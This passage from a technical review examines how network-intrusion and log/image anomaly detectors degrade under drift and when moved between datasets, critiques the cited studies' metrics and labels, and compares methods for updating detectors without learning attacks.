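Such errors lower the measured AUROC because harmless flows labelled as attacks count against the detector when it gives them low scores. But the known errors are too few to explain the inversion. The recording has about 258 million flows labelled as attacks from 2014 and 2015. Even if all 70 million mislabelled flows were among them, they would make up 27%. If each of those also scored lower than every normal flow, an autoencoder with a true AUROC of 81% would still have a measured AUROC of 59%,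 not 20%. There may be more errors among addresses that nobody has checked.

Dragoi and colleagues mixed mislabelled attacks into the training data of the masked-feature model and saw the same decline over time. They conclude that labelling problems didn't cause it. This experiment does make errors in the training labels an unlikely cause, but it left the test labels unchanged, so errors there could still contribute. They also caution that the labels may miss some anomalies because they rely on existing software and rules.

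### One network and one large change

All eleven detectors failed after the same change on the same network, so their failures shouldn't be counted as eleven separate pieces of evidence. The last column of the main table also averages just two years. The recording contains one clear example of a catastrophic shift, plus several years in which some detectors performed well. A defender can't use it to estimate how often such a shift happens.

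An ordinary company's normal traffic is more varied than one server's, as Dragoi and colleagues acknowledge. That variety could make the traffic drift more gently, since no single change would affect most of it, but it also gives an intruder more to hide among. With only three training runs and one basic group of settings, small differences between detectors mean little, though better settings seem unlikely to turn 20% into 80%. The results also don't show how many alarms an analyst would have seen, because they don't include detection rates at a fixed false-alarm rate.

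Newer results for fixed detectors on the same three periods are hard to find. OpenCodePapers' leaderboard for the benchmark, *unsupervised anomaly detection on anoshift*, lists the original detectors from 2022 and Li and colleagues' work from February 2023. *Shift Detection and Adaptation for Network Intrusion Detection* (2025) uses the Kyoto data, but with classifiers trained on labelled attacks. It also reports that the public code from Han and colleagues contained prepared data only for 2007 and 2011, with a different number of features from AnoShift's. Han and colleagues' scores on the Kyoto data therefore can't be compared directly with those in the main table.

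## Moving a detector to another network, and evidence from logs and images

The Kyoto recording contains one large change on one network. Researchers can get more examples of change by training a detector on one network and testing it on another. A company does something similar when it buys a detector trained elsewhere or installs its own in a new branch office. But normal traffic, attacks and the way software measures them can all differ between two networks, which makes it harder to tell why a detector fails after a move.

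### Four detectors trained on normal traffic

Verkerken and colleagues ran this test on four detectors trained only on normal flows: the autoencoder described earlier, a one-class SVM, an isolation forest and PCA. They trained and tuned each detector on CIC-IDS2017 and tested it on CSE-CIC-IDS2018 without changing its weights or threshold, then did the same in the opposite direction.

The two datasets are closely related. The Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity helped make both and generated the normal traffic with a program that imitates the habits of real users. The 2017 network had 14 machines, and the 2018 network had 500 in Amazon's cloud. Verkerken and colleagues chose this pair because they assumed that normal traffic has the same distribution in both, so what a detector learned from one should apply to the other.

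The table gives their AUROCs and detection rates. The false-alarm rates follow from their detection rates, precision and test-set sizes.

| Detector | Trained on | AUROC, same dataset | AUROC, other dataset | False-alarm rate, same dataset | False-alarm rate, other dataset | Detection rate, other dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 2017 | 97.8% | 64.3% | 16% | 81% | 90% |
| Autoencoder | 2018 | 92.0% | 57.5% | 23% | 91% | 83% |
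| One-class SVM | 2017 | 97.1% | 64.1% | 27% | 73% | 93% |
| One-class SVM | 2018 | 94.2% | 77.4% | 20% | 99.6% | 99.9% |
| Isolation forest | 2017 | 95.8% | 64.3% | 15% | 31% | 36% |
| Isolation forest | 2018 | 90.6% | 58.8% | 21% | 89% | 82% |
| PCA | 2017 | 93.7% | 66.6% | 18% | 60% | 78% |
| PCA | 2018 | 84.9% | 63.4% | 36% | 92% | 99.5% |

The average AUROC fell from 93% to 65%. All eight detectors stayed above 50%, the level of chance, though the autoencoder trained on the 2018 data came close to it. Most detectors did not stay above 50% on the last years of the Kyoto traffic.

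The one-class SVM trained on the 2018 data kept the best ranking, with an AUROC of 77.4%, but with its existing threshold it raised an alarm on nearly every flow, normal or not. Its kernel, the function that measures how similar two flows are, falls towards zero with distance, so flows some way from the training data all get about the same score. That may be why nearly all of them triggered an alarm. A new threshold would have helped this detector somewhat, but it would have done little for the autoencoder trained on the same data, which had also lost most of its ability to rank attacks above normal flows.

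F1 scores hide this failure. If a share $\pi$ of the test flows are attacks, a detector that flags every flow has a precision of $\pi$ and a detection rate of 1, so

$$F_1 = \frac{2\pi}{1+\pi}.$$

About 74% of the flows in the 2017 test set are attacks, so flagging every flow gives an F1 of 84.8%. The one-class SVM's reported F1 after the move is the same. Readers who saw only that score might think the detector still worked.

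### Did the attacks change, or the normal traffic?

Verkerken and colleagues attribute the drop to differences in the mix of attacks between the datasets. These differences probably explain part of the drop, but two of the team's results suggest that most of it has other causes.

The autoencoder trained on the 2017 data raised false alarms on 16% of normal flows from 2017 and 81% of those from 2018. The recorded normal traffic must have changed, because false alarms involve only normal flows and a change in the attacks could not cause the increase. This contradicts the assumption behind the choice of datasets.

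The autoencoder trained on 2018 data had an AUROC of 57.5% on the 2017 test set, compared with 97.8% for the one trained on 2017 data. The attacks in that test set are therefore easy to separate from its normal traffic, at least for a detector trained on 2017 data.

A second study of autoencoders found almost the same drop. Cantone, Marrocco and Bria (2024), in *On the Cross-Dataset Generalization of Machine Learning for Network Intrusion Detection*, describe work by Sičić and colleagues, who trained autoencoders and PCA on four datasets that share one set of features. The autoencoders' average AUROC was 96.6% when they were tested on the dataset they were trained on, and 61.1% over the 12 pairs in which the training and test datasets differed. PCA fell from 95.8% to 51.6%. Both methods ranked flows worse than chance for some pairs.

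### Do classifiers trained on attacks transfer any better?

Verkerken and colleagues expected detectors trained only on normal data to transfer to another network better than supervised classifiers, which learn from labelled examples of attacks and normal traffic. This is plausible because a classifier can come to rely on details of the particular attacks in its training data.

In *On Generalisability of Machine Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Layeghy and Portmann (2022) tested seven models, some supervised and some unsupervised, on four datasets. No model did well on all four, but the unsupervised ones generally transferred better.

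Comparing F1 scores can exaggerate such an advantage. If half of the test flows are attacks, flagging every flow gives an F1 of 66.7%. A detector with an F1 of 95% on its own network could therefore fail completely on a new one by flagging every flow, yet lose only 28 points. A classifier that fails by calling every flow normal catches no attacks and has an F1 of zero. A smaller loss of F1 may therefore reflect which kind of error a model makes rather than better transfer.

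AUROC avoids this problem, and two studies that report it found the opposite. Cantone and colleagues trained four supervised classifiers on the same pair of datasets that Verkerken and colleagues used. The classifiers' average AUROC fell from 98% to 73%, a slightly smaller drop than that of the normal-only detectors, and their final average was higher. The best classifier was linear discriminant analysis, a simple method that draws a flat boundary between the classes. It reached 82% and 85% in the two directions, while a single decision tree fell to 59% and 58%.

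This doesn't settle the matter either, because the two studies cleaned and sampled the data differently. Cantone and colleagues also kept the destination port as a feature, while Verkerken and colleagues removed it. In addition, the two datasets contain many of the same attacks, often made with the same tools, which gave the supervised classifiers an advantage they would not have against new attacks.

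The supervised classifiers' thresholds failed even when the ranking was good. XGBoost, trained on the 2017 data, had an AUROC of 80% on the 2018 data but an F1 of only 26%. Over all their experiments, Cantone and colleagues measured a fall in the Matthews correlation coefficient from 94.6% to 29.4%. This coefficient is the correlation between a classifier's decisions and the true labels, and is zero for random guesses.

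The drop can be even larger between industrial networks. In *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks*, Hakim, Uddin and Anich (2026) trained four supervised models, a decision tree and three small neural networks, on traffic from a test network of industrial and household devices. F1 was 97% on that network. It fell to 18–28% on Gotham, which was recorded from 104 connected devices, and to 9–13% on WUSTL-IIoT-2021, which comes from an industrial control system.

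These scores are close to what a useless detector would get. At the natural attack rates of 10.6% on Gotham and 7.3% on WUSTL, flagging every flow gives F1 scores of 19% and 14%. The decision tree did almost exactly that on WUSTL, flagging 98% of attacks and about 99% of normal flows. One of the neural networks did worse, flagging about 99% of normal flows but only 67% of attacks.

Hakim and colleagues found that WUSTL gave higher F1 scores than Gotham in "balanced" samples but lower ones in natural samples, and they conclude that the choice of test set can reverse which network looks harder. But their accuracy, precision and detection rates imply that attacks made up about 37% of the flows in the balanced WUSTL sample and only 10% in the balanced Gotham sample. This difference largely explains the reversal, so F1 is a poor measure for comparing networks unless the share of attacks is the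 same.

### When the same feature name means different things

A detector can fail on a new network because the software there describes the same traffic differently. Al-Riyami, Lisitsa and Coenen (2022), in *Cross-Datasets Evaluation of Machine Learning Models for Intrusion Detection Systems*, found an example with supervised classifiers. In their earlier experiments, the classifiers had F1 scores of about 99% when trained and tested on the same dataset, but no more than 36% when trained on one of two datasets, NSL-KDD and gureKDD, and tested on the other. They had concluded that the classifiers learned very little about intrusions that would be useful elsewhere.

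To find the cause, they trained random forests of 5,000 trees and compared the features that the best and worst trees relied on. The problem was the "service" feature, which has 70 possible names in NSL-KDD and 24 in gureKDD. Web traffic, for example, is always "http" in gureKDD but has four names in NSL-KDD, depending on the port.

Al-Riyami and colleagues then renamed the services in gureKDD to match. The table gives F1 scores for random forests before and after this change.

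| Training data | Test data | Before renaming | After renaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSL-KDD | gureKDD | 30% | 99% to 100% |
| gureKDD | NSL-KDD | 4% | 91% to 93% |

A mismatch in one column caused nearly all of the apparent failure. Both datasets follow the specification of a 1999 competition, so their traffic may be more alike than that of two present-day networks, and the classifiers would probably do worse if moved between real networks. Still, the example shows that a cross-dataset score can be very misleading when nobody has compared the features.

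The WUSTL results have a similar weakness. Hakim and colleagues found only 16 features that all three of their datasets supported, covering broad port categories, the protocol and four TCP flags (markers that open, close or acknowledge a connection). The WUSTL data contain no flags, so the researchers set all four to zero. The classifiers had learned to treat a zero as "flag not set", but in WUSTL it means "not recorded". This could explain part of the fall in performance on WUSTL, though not the fall on Gotham, where the flags are available.

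On Gotham, the port categories are a more likely cause. The decision tree's most influential feature marks flows that have no destination port. In training, 40.5% of attack flows had no destination port, compared with 0.4% in Gotham and 0.1% in WUSTL. Hakim and colleagues had grouped the ports into categories to stop the classifiers from memorising port numbers, but the classifiers relied on the categories instead.

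A changed definition is still a problem for defenders. If an update to the monitoring software renames a service, the feature vectors change and false alarms may rise, as with any other drift. But correcting the software or translating the names would fix this faster than retraining the detector.

### Errors in the CIC datasets

Different feature names can't explain the results of Verkerken and colleagues, because the same program, CICFlowMeter, produced the features of both their datasets. But the program itself has faults. Cantone and colleagues summarise several investigations of the 2017 data:

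- Engelen and colleagues found problems in how the makers generated traffic, built flows, calculated features and assigned labels. They rebuilt and relabelled more than 20% of the original flows.
- Rosay and colleagues found duplicated and miscalculated features, wrongly identified protocols and inconsistent rules for when a TCP connection ends.
- Lanvin and colleagues found duplicated traffic and mislabelled attacks.
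- Liu and colleagues estimated that 6.7% of labels in the 2017 data and 7.5% in the 2018 data were wrong. For some attacks, the share was over 75%.

A fault in the software can affect two networks differently. For example, if the software cuts a long connection into several flows whenever certain packets arrive, it will do so more often on a network where those packets are common. Flow durations and byte counts would then differ between the networks even if their users behaved identically. Such faults could explain some of the false alarms in the tests by Verkerken and colleagues.

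Wrong labels are a less convincing explanation of the drop, because each test set has the same labels for every detector. On the 2018 test set, the autoencoder trained on 2018 data had an AUROC of 92.0%, and the one trained on 2017 data had 64.3%. Label errors may have lowered both scores, but they would have to favour the 2018 detector heavily to produce a gap of 28 points. Tuning on labels from the same dataset gives that detector some advantage of this kind, though probably a small one, since its training used no attacks.

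Cantone and colleagues found that correcting the data did not close the gap for supervised classifiers. They used Rosay and colleagues' corrected version of the 2017 data and applied the same software to the 2018 recordings. For classifiers trained on 2017 data and tested on 2018 data, the average correlation with the true labels was 31% with the original features and 11% with the corrected ones. In the other direction, it was 40% and 35%. Nobody seems to have repeated this comparison with the autoencoder or the one-class SVM.

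### Traces of the simulator

The corrected datasets still contain simulated attacks, which are far more repetitive than real ones would be. One slow denial-of-service attack in the corrected 2018 data accounts for 105,550 flows, but Cantone and colleagues found only 56 different feature vectors among them. In a flood attack from the same year, every flow has a mean packet length of 140.571429 bytes. The 2017 version of this flood attack has three clusters of packet lengths, so the people who ran it probably used different settings.

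A classifier can do very well on such data without learning much about attacks. The classifiers that Cantone and colleagues trained were about 91% accurate within a dataset when they used only one feature. One of the most informative features in the corrected 2018 data is the initial TCP window size, the amount of data that a machine offers to accept at the start of a connection. The operating system largely determines this number, so a classifier may be recognising the attacker's machine rather than the attack. Cantone and colleagues also compared each attack across the datasets and found that only Slowloris had similar features in both years. Performance on Slowloris fell by an average of 39% between datasets, compared with 84% for the other attacks.

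Repetitive attacks are mainly a problem for supervised classifiers. A detector trained on normal traffic is more affected by repetition in that traffic. If 14 machines with a few operating systems generate all of it, the detector may learn such a narrow range of normal behaviour that almost anything on a network of 500 machines looks unusual. Real offices have more varied traffic, so a detector trained in one might raise fewer false alarms after a move. The drops that Verkerken and colleagues measured are therefore good evidence that the recorded normal traffic shifted, but they don't reliably indicate how large the shift would be between two real companies. *Towards Secure and Generalizable Machine Learning for Network Intrusion Detection* (Verkerken, 2025), a doctoral thesis, lists better datasets and better generalisation as separate directions for future research.

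### Ten years on one backbone link

Using real traffic recorded in one place avoids both the simulator and the change of network. *MAWIFlow Benchmark* (Schraven, Windmann and Niggemann, 2025) uses recordings from a link that carries internet traffic between Japan and the United States. The dataset has about three million flows from each of three months, January 2011, 2016 and 2021, with features extracted by the same software. All the models tested are supervised.

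The table gives AUROCs on the 2021 traffic. The neural network combines convolutional layers, which detect local patterns, with recurrent layers, which process a sequence step by step.

| Training data | Random forest | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 90% | 89% |
| 2011 | 61% | 79% |

The random forest was slightly better on traffic from its own year and much worse on traffic from ten years later. Age does not fully explain this, because a random forest trained on the newer 2016 traffic did even worse, at 55%. Adding the 2016 traffic to the 2011 training data also lowered the neural network's AUROC, much as more years of training data had made the masked-feature model worse on the Kyoto traffic.

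The main weakness of this study is its labels, which came from older anomaly detectors rather than an analyst. Four detectors, each with three settings, examined the recordings, and a statistical method combined their alarms. Schraven and colleagues counted traffic without any alarm as normal and everything else as anomalous, including traffic in groups of alarms that the statistical method had rejected. Their accuracy, precision and detection rates imply that about 72% of the flows from 2011, 56% from 2016 and 74% from 2021 were labelled anomalous. Attacks can't make up such a large share of the flows on an ordinary internet link.

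The classifiers therefore learned to reproduce the labels assigned by a group of other detectors. If those detectors responded differently to the 2021 traffic, the same kind of flow could be labelled normal in one year and anomalous in another. The AUROC would then fall even if the traffic had stayed the same.

Rescaling may have added to the drop. Schraven and colleagues divided each feature by its range, and their description suggests they did this separately for each year. The range depends only on the smallest and largest values, so one unusually long flow in 2021 could shrink the rescaled durations of all the other flows from that year. A random forest would be sensitive to this because it compares each feature with fixed cut-offs.

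The study shows that supervised classifiers can perform worse over time on real traffic, but how much worse is uncertain. It also provides little evidence about detectors trained only on normal data. Schraven and colleagues list unsupervised detectors among the models to test next.

### Logs

Comparisons using computer logs are cleaner in one respect, because the detector stays on the same machines. False alarms still multiplied on the Chinese power grid. In Han and colleagues' test on supercomputer logs, the detector that was not updated produced 6,585 false alarms and missed 39 anomalies, so false alarms made up 99% of its errors.

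This resembles the result for the moved autoencoder, which still caught most attacks but also raised alarms on most normal flows. In both cases, the detector mainly got worse at recognizing normal data. The result is less like the inverted ranking on the late Kyoto traffic, though error counts at one threshold can't rule out that the ranking also got worse.

F-scores from successive periods are a poor way to measure such a decline because, like AUPRC, they depend on how common anomalies are. With these error counts, F1 would be 60% if the detector had caught 5,000 anomalies in that period and 23% if it had caught 1,000.

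Logs have a version of the service-name problem too. Before a detector such as DeepLog can predict the next event, other software has to sort each log line into an event type. If an update rewords a routine message, that software may assign it a new type, which the detector will not predict even though the machine is doing the same work as before.

### Images

With images, researchers can change the conditions without changing the anomalies. Cao and colleagues trained detectors on normal images from one setting and tested them on images from the same setting and from others, using four datasets. The changes included new lighting, poses and backgrounds. A scratched part is still scratched under different lighting, so the correct labels stay the same and the change is covariate shift in the strict sense. Existing detectors became much less effective under these changes. Standard methods for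 making image classifiers robust did not work well for this task, because they rely on labelled examples of every class and there were no labelled anomalies.

A simplified example shows how lighting can make an autoencoder fail. Suppose the autoencoder inspects photographs of grey metal plates, with pixel values between 0 and 1, and always rebuilds a clean plate at the original brightness. A scratch makes 2% of the pixels lighter by 0.25 and another 2% darker by 0.25. The mean squared error is $0.04 \times 0.25^2 = 0.0025$ for a scratched plate and 0 for a clean one, so a threshold of 0.001 separates them.

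If an aging lamp makes every photograph darker by 0.1, the error rises by $0.1^2 = 0.01$. Clean plates now score 0.01 and scratched ones 0.0125. The AUROC is still 100%, but every clean plate raises an alarm. Resetting the threshold would fix this.

If the light comes through a window instead, the darkening varies from one photograph to the next, say evenly between 0 and 0.2. A clean plate photographed on a dull afternoon can then score 0.04, far higher than a scratched plate photographed at noon. The AUROC falls to about 58%, and the old threshold gives false alarms on 84% of clean plates. No new threshold would help much, because the score now depends mostly on the daylight.

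This pattern matches the network results, as far as the two can be compared. A harmless change raises the scores of normal items, so the threshold fails. Whether the ranking also fails depends on how much the increase varies between items, compared with the difference that an anomaly makes. A company's traffic is more like the window than the ageing lamp, because a new service or office changes some flows a lot and others not at all. In networks, attackers also change their methods, which has no equivalent in the photographs.

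### The measurements side by side

The table lists the studies with scores before and after a change. "Normal-only" means that training used no attacks, though known attacks may have influenced the tuning. Scores in different units can't be compared across rows.

| Study | Type of shift | Detector | Score before | Score after | Main confound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verkerken and colleagues | 2017 network to 2018 network | Autoencoder, normal-only | AUROC 97.8% | 64.3% | Simulated traffic, different attack mix |
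| Verkerken and colleagues | 2018 network to 2017 network | Autoencoder, normal-only | AUROC 92.0% | 57.5% | Simulated traffic, different attack mix |
| Verkerken and colleagues | 2018 network to 2017 network | One-class SVM, normal-only | AUROC 94.2% | 77.4% | Simulated traffic, different attack mix |
| Sičić and colleagues, described by Cantone and colleagues | Between four datasets | Autoencoder, normal-only | AUROC 96.6% | 61.1% | Differences in how each dataset was made |
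| Cantone and colleagues | Between 2017 and 2018 networks | Four supervised classifiers | Correlation 94.6% | 29.4% | Repetitive simulated attacks |
| Hakim and colleagues | To two other device networks | Four supervised classifiers | F1 97% | 18–28% and 9–13% | Few shared features, missing TCP flags |
| Al-Riyami and colleagues | Between two datasets | Supervised random forest | F1 about 99% | 30% and 4% | Service names, which caused most of the drop |
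| Schraven and colleagues | Ten years on one link | Supervised random forest | AUROC 90% | 61% | Labels from other detectors |
| Schraven and colleagues | Ten years on one link | Supervised neural network | AUROC 89% | 79% | Labels from other detectors |
| Han and colleagues | 18 weeks of logs from one device | DeepLog, normal-only | 45 false alarms a week | 1,678 | Unknown growth in log volume |

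## Updating a detector without teaching it the attacks

A detector that never updates keeps raising alarms on new kinds of normal traffic. Retraining it on recent data can help, but if those data contain unnoticed attacks, the detector learns to treat them as normal too. Unlabelled data don't always contain enough information to distinguish a new backup service from data theft, so every updating method has to assume something about how drift differs from an attack.

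### A running mean that learns to accept a theft

Suppose that a machine normally sends 100 megabytes a day, and a detector raises an alarm when a day's total is more than 30 megabytes above a stored mean. The first version of the detector keeps the mean at 100. The second moves the mean a tenth of the way towards each day's total $x_t$:

$$m_t = 0.9\,m_{t-1} + 0.1\,x_t.$$

The third does the same, but skips any day that raised an alarm.

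An intruder then starts copying files, 2 megabytes on the first day, 4 on the second, and so on. With daily updates, the gap between the day's total and the stored mean, $e_t = x_t - m_{t-1}$, follows $e_{t+1} = 0.9\,e_t + 2$. The gap rises towards 20 megabytes and never reaches the 30 needed to cause an alarm. After 150 days the intruder is taking 300 megabytes a day and has stolen about 23 gigabytes.

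| What happens | Fixed mean | Mean updated every day | Mean updated only on days without an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft that grows by 2 MB a day | Alarms from day 16 | No alarms | No alarms |
| Sudden theft of 200 MB a day | Alarms every day | Alarms for 19 days, then none | Alarms every day |
| New backup of 200 MB a day | Alarms every day | Alarms for 19 days, then none | Alarms every day |

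Leaving suspicious days out of the updates doesn't stop the slow theft, because no day looks suspicious, and it makes the backup raise alarms indefinitely. Slower updates restrict the intruder but prolong the false alarms. If the mean moved only a hundredth of the way toward each day's value, a theft could grow by at most 0.3 megabytes a day without eventually raising an alarm, but the backup would raise alarms for 189 days.

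A deep detector represents normal data with its weights instead of a single mean. Updating it carries the same danger, because each round of training tends to lower the anomaly scores of whatever the new data contain, including any attacks.

### Asking analysts about a few items

Han and colleagues' system, OWAD, relies on analysts to keep attacks out of the new training data. It works in five steps.

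1. OWAD converts the scores to its calibrated scale.
2. It sorts the calibrated scores of old and new items into bins and measures how much the two histograms differ. It then shuffles old and new items together, splits them at random and measures the difference again, 1,000 times. If fewer than about 5% of the random splits differ as much as the real data, OWAD counts this as a shift.
3. It searches for a small set of new items that, together with the old items worth keeping, reproduces the histogram of new scores.
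4. An analyst labels the selected new items and removes any attacks.
5. The detector trains on the remaining selection, with a penalty for changing important weights.

The third step saves most of the labelling. Suppose 100 old items fall evenly into five bins. Of 100 new items, 10 fall into each of the first four bins and 60 into the last. OWAD could reproduce the new pattern by keeping 10 old items from each of the first four bins and all 20 from the last, then adding 40 new items from the last bin. The analyst would label only those 40 new items instead of all 100. In practice, this step uses finer bins and always includes new items whose scores fall outside the old range.

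In the fifth step, the detector minimises

$$L(\theta) + \lambda\sum_i \Omega_i\,(\theta_i-\theta_i^{\text{old}})^2,$$

where $L$ is its usual training loss and $\theta_i$ are its weights. The importance $\Omega_i$ is large if a small change in that weight would strongly affect the detector's output on old items, and the items kept in the third step count most. Weights that matter only for outdated items can change freely. This should let the detector forget a service that the company has shut down without forgetting the ones still running.

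For the network test, Han and colleagues trained Kitsune's autoencoders on 50,000 normal flows from the 2007 Kyoto traffic and updated them once, with data from 2011. The AUROC rose by 9 points to 88% on 2011 traffic, and by 22 points to 75% on 2013 traffic. Ordinary retraining on items that scored close to the threshold gave 85% and 72%, so most of the gain came from having new labelled data at all. Retraining on the items that OWAD selected gave 87% and 74%, so its choice of items added about two points and the penalty on weights about one. Calibration mattered more than either, since without it the statistical test missed a shift in the network data and the gains from updating fell to 2 and 10 points.

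One recommendation is to label 10% of the new network data, or 5,000 flows once a year. At one minute per flow, that would take an analyst about 83 hours. This is far less work than labelling everything, but a small security team may still not have the time.

The log test used DeepLog as the detector and compared OWAD with other methods given the same labelling budget, at most 30% of the new items. UNLEARN trains on labelled mistakes, and TRANSCENDENT selects items that fit the old data poorly. Each method updated the detector once, in the first period.

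| Update | False alarms, first period | Missed anomalies, first period | False alarms, third period | Missed anomalies, third period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,404 | 135 | 6,585 | 39 |
| Retraining on old and new items | 2,238 | 233 | 6,213 | 28 |
| UNLEARN | 3,350 | 105 | 7,369 | 26 |
| TRANSCENDENT | 1,508 | 552 | 3,237 | 106 |
| OWAD | 1,491 | 120 | 2,519 | 35 |

TRANSCENDENT removed nearly as many false alarms as OWAD in the first period, but the updated detector missed four times as many anomalies as the original. The detector updated with UNLEARN raised 39% more false alarms than the one with no update. Even correct labels therefore don't guarantee a better detector. On the network data, UNLEARN also did worse than no update when 5%, 20% or 40% of the new items were labeled. When nearly all of them were labeled, some of the other methods beat OWAD.

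OWAD's result is good, but it leaves analysts plenty of work. The reported F1 scores imply that the update raised precision in the third period from about 27% to 48%, so more than half of the alarms were still false. The detector caught about 2,400 anomalies with or without the update, by the same calculation. The comparison is also inexact, because Han and colleagues report OWAD's first-period F1 as 82% in one table and 89% in another.

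They recommend updating early. Updating in the first period gave an F1 of about 65% in the third, while updating in the second gave less than 45%. They suggest that by the second period the shift had grown too large to repair easily. This is odd, since the later update used more recent data. They also describe these logs as extremely irregular, so the pattern may not hold elsewhere.

OWAD relies on analysts to tell drift from attack. The experiments on public datasets didn't test this, because they used the datasets' own labels, as if the analyst never made a mistake. Suppose a contractor starts to manage a company's servers with a remote-control program that intruders also use. The analyst sees encrypted sessions to an unfamiliar address, and the flow records don't include their contents. Marking them all as normal teaches the detector to accept an intruder who uses the same program, while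 marking them all as attacks lets the false alarms continue. The analyst may be able to phone the contractor about a few sessions, but can't check 5,000 flows that way.

### Recentring every batch

Adaptive Centered Representations, a method from Li and colleagues, needs no labels after deployment and leaves the detector's weights unchanged. It relies on batch normalization, a common neural network layer that subtracts a batch's mean from each feature and divides by its standard deviation. A deployed network normally uses means and standard deviations stored during training. In this method, the network computes them from each new batch instead, which removes any change that affects every normal item equally.

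A simplified version with one feature illustrates how this works. Suppose that a share $p$ of the flows in a batch has one value and the rest have another. The anomaly score is the squared distance from the batch mean, in standard deviations. It works out as

$$s_{\text{group } p} = \frac{1-p}{p}, \qquad s_{\text{rest}} = \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

If 5% of the flows are attacks, the attacks get a score of 19 and the normal flows get 0.05. A software update that changes every normal flow at once doesn't change these scores, as long as the attacks still differ from the normal flows. The method handles a gradual rollout less well. If 5% of computers have the new software and each makes as many flows as the others, their harmless flows also get a score of 19.

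Switching to batch statistics isn't enough, because the network also has to learn features that remain useful after recentring. When Li and colleagues made only the switch, in an image classifier tested on noisy photographs of which 1% were anomalies, its AUROC fell from 75.6% with stored statistics to 62.5% with batch statistics.

Training on the Kyoto data therefore treated each year from 2006 to 2010 as a separate task. In each task, about 80% of the flows came from that year, and flows from other years served as artificial anomalies. Training pulled the majority towards a centre and pushed the artificial anomalies away from it. Because five years give only five tasks, rearranging the columns of the flow records provided more. Both Deep SVDD and the detector with learned transformations were trained this way.

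| Attacks in the test data | Deep SVDD, fixed | Deep SVDD, recentred | Learned transformations, fixed | Learned transformations, recentred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 34.6% | 62.0% | 40.7% | 62.5% |
| 5% | 34.7% | 61.3% | 40.9% | 62.2% |
| 10% | 34.7% | 60.4% | 41.0% | 62.3% |
| 20% | 34.7% | 59.1% | 41.0% | 62.0% |

These AUROCs are for 2014 and 2015, the years on which almost every fixed detector did no better than chance. Two quite different detectors improved by more than 20 points without any new labels, which is a substantial gain. But an AUROC of 62% is still poor. If the scores of attacks and normal flows followed bell curves of equal width, a detector with this AUROC would catch only about 3% of attacks at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

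Li and colleagues also prove a limit on how much worse the average loss can be on new data than on the training tasks. The limit is proportional to the total variation distance between the new and old data after batch normalization. Normalization gives both the same mean and variance, which may make the distance small, but they don't prove how small. A switch from mostly TCP to mostly UDP traffic could change how features relate to each other in ways that matching the mean and variance can't undo.

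The method works only if most flows in each batch are normal, which can stop being true during a flood attack. If 90% of the flows in the simplified example are attacks, each attack scores 0.11 and each normal flow scores 9, so the detector would flag the normal flows and miss the attacks. The table only covers attack shares up to 20%, but at least 80% of the flows in the original Kyoto recording are labeled as attacks, so an operator monitoring that network directly could not use the method as tested.

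A batch can also have an unrepresentative majority without any attack. At three in the morning, nearly all flows may come from the backup system, so a doctor who logs in to check a patient's record would look anomalous. Mixing flows from a whole day would help but would delay the alarms. Unlike the damage from retraining, the damage from a flood is temporary, because the next batch after it ends has its own statistics and the attack doesn't change the weights.

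### Training on items that look normal

Test-time adaptation changes the detector's weights using unlabelled data. The usual safeguard is to train only on items that the current detector classifies as normal, as in the third version of the running mean. Huang and colleagues add further safeguards in their 2026 method, RTTAD.

The starting point is an autoencoder that learns to rebuild normal items from partly hidden features. A second task is to predict the code of the complete item from the code of the hidden version. When unlabelled test data arrive, RTTAD repeats the following steps:

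1. It scores every item and picks out those that seem clearly normal or clearly anomalous, using a statistical model of the scores to set the limits.
2. It trains the autoencoder to rebuild the apparently normal items better and the apparent anomalies *worse*.
3. It moves the codes of apparently normal items closer to those of their three nearest known normal items, and moves the codes of apparent anomalies away from theirs.
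4. It adds the apparently normal items to the known ones and starts again, until too few clear cases remain.

Huang and colleagues tested this on 15 datasets, using clustering to simulate drift. They trained on part of the largest cluster of normal items and put the other clusters into the test data. They also removed individual parts of the method to see which mattered.

| Version | Mean AUROC over 15 datasets |
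|---|---|
| No updating | 78.3% |
| Complete method | 84.1% |
| Updating without comparing codes to known normal items | 64.3% |
| Updating without retaining earlier normal patterns | 65.9% |

Updating without either safeguard did much worse than leaving the detector alone, so an update can do harm even if it trains mainly on items that seem normal. The complete method also had a lower AUROC than the fixed detector on one dataset of diabetes tests (57.2% compared with 59.2%).

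The gain of about six points is harder to apply to networks. None of the 15 datasets contains network traffic, and the largest has 11,183 items. Clustering changes only the normal data, and only once, and it doesn't simulate attackers who adapt. The method also processes the whole test set several times before giving final scores, but an intrusion detector has to raise alarms as traffic arrives.

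RTTAD assumes that confident scores are mostly correct. Among four datasets that Huang and colleagues examined, this held for the apparently normal items, of which at least 74% were normal in each of the first four rounds. But on a dataset of handwritten digits, only 7% of the apparent anomalies were real in the first round, and none were in the next three. The AUROC on that dataset still rose from 41% to 73%, so wrong labels don't always ruin the update. They would be dangerous, though, if every computer in a company started using a new program overnight and the program's flows looked clearly anomalous. RTTAD would then train the detector to rebuild those flows worse, which would make the false alarms harder to remove.

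Kim, Park and Choo (2023), in *When Model Meets New Normals*, propose a simpler method for time series, which are sequences of measurements such as sensor readings. It combines both kinds of running mean. The first part tracks the trend,

$$\mu_t = \gamma\,\mu_{t-w} + (1-\gamma)\,\hat\mu,$$

where $\hat\mu$ is the mean of the latest $w$ readings and $\gamma$ controls how slowly the trend moves. An autoencoder rebuilds the readings after subtracting this trend. The trend uses *every* reading, including those that raised an alarm, so that the detector can follow a large harmless change. The second part updates the autoencoder's weights, but only on readings that the detector predicts to be normal.

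Across nine datasets, most chosen because their data shifted, the method raised a plain autoencoder's AUROC on eight and left it unchanged on the ninth, which had hardly shifted. The method's two parts depend on each other. On readings from a Mars mission, the plain autoencoder had an F1 of 26.3%. Updating the weights alone reduced this to 1.9%, while using both parts raised it to 44.0%. Updating the weights alone barely changed the AUROC, which fell from 64.5% to 64.0%, so the updates probably damaged the fit between the scores and the threshold more than the ranking of the scores.

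Kim and colleagues also tested the method on the Kyoto traffic. The autoencoder's AUROC rose from 44.1% to 63.9% on 2011–2013, and from 20.8% to 42.4% on 2014–2015. Even after the second gain, the detector still tended to rank attacks as more normal than normal flows. The method assumes that most new data are normal, but these test sets consist mostly of attacks, so the running mean probably shifted toward the attacks. The 42.4% also isn't directly comparable with the 62% that Li and colleagues reported, because their test data contained few attacks.

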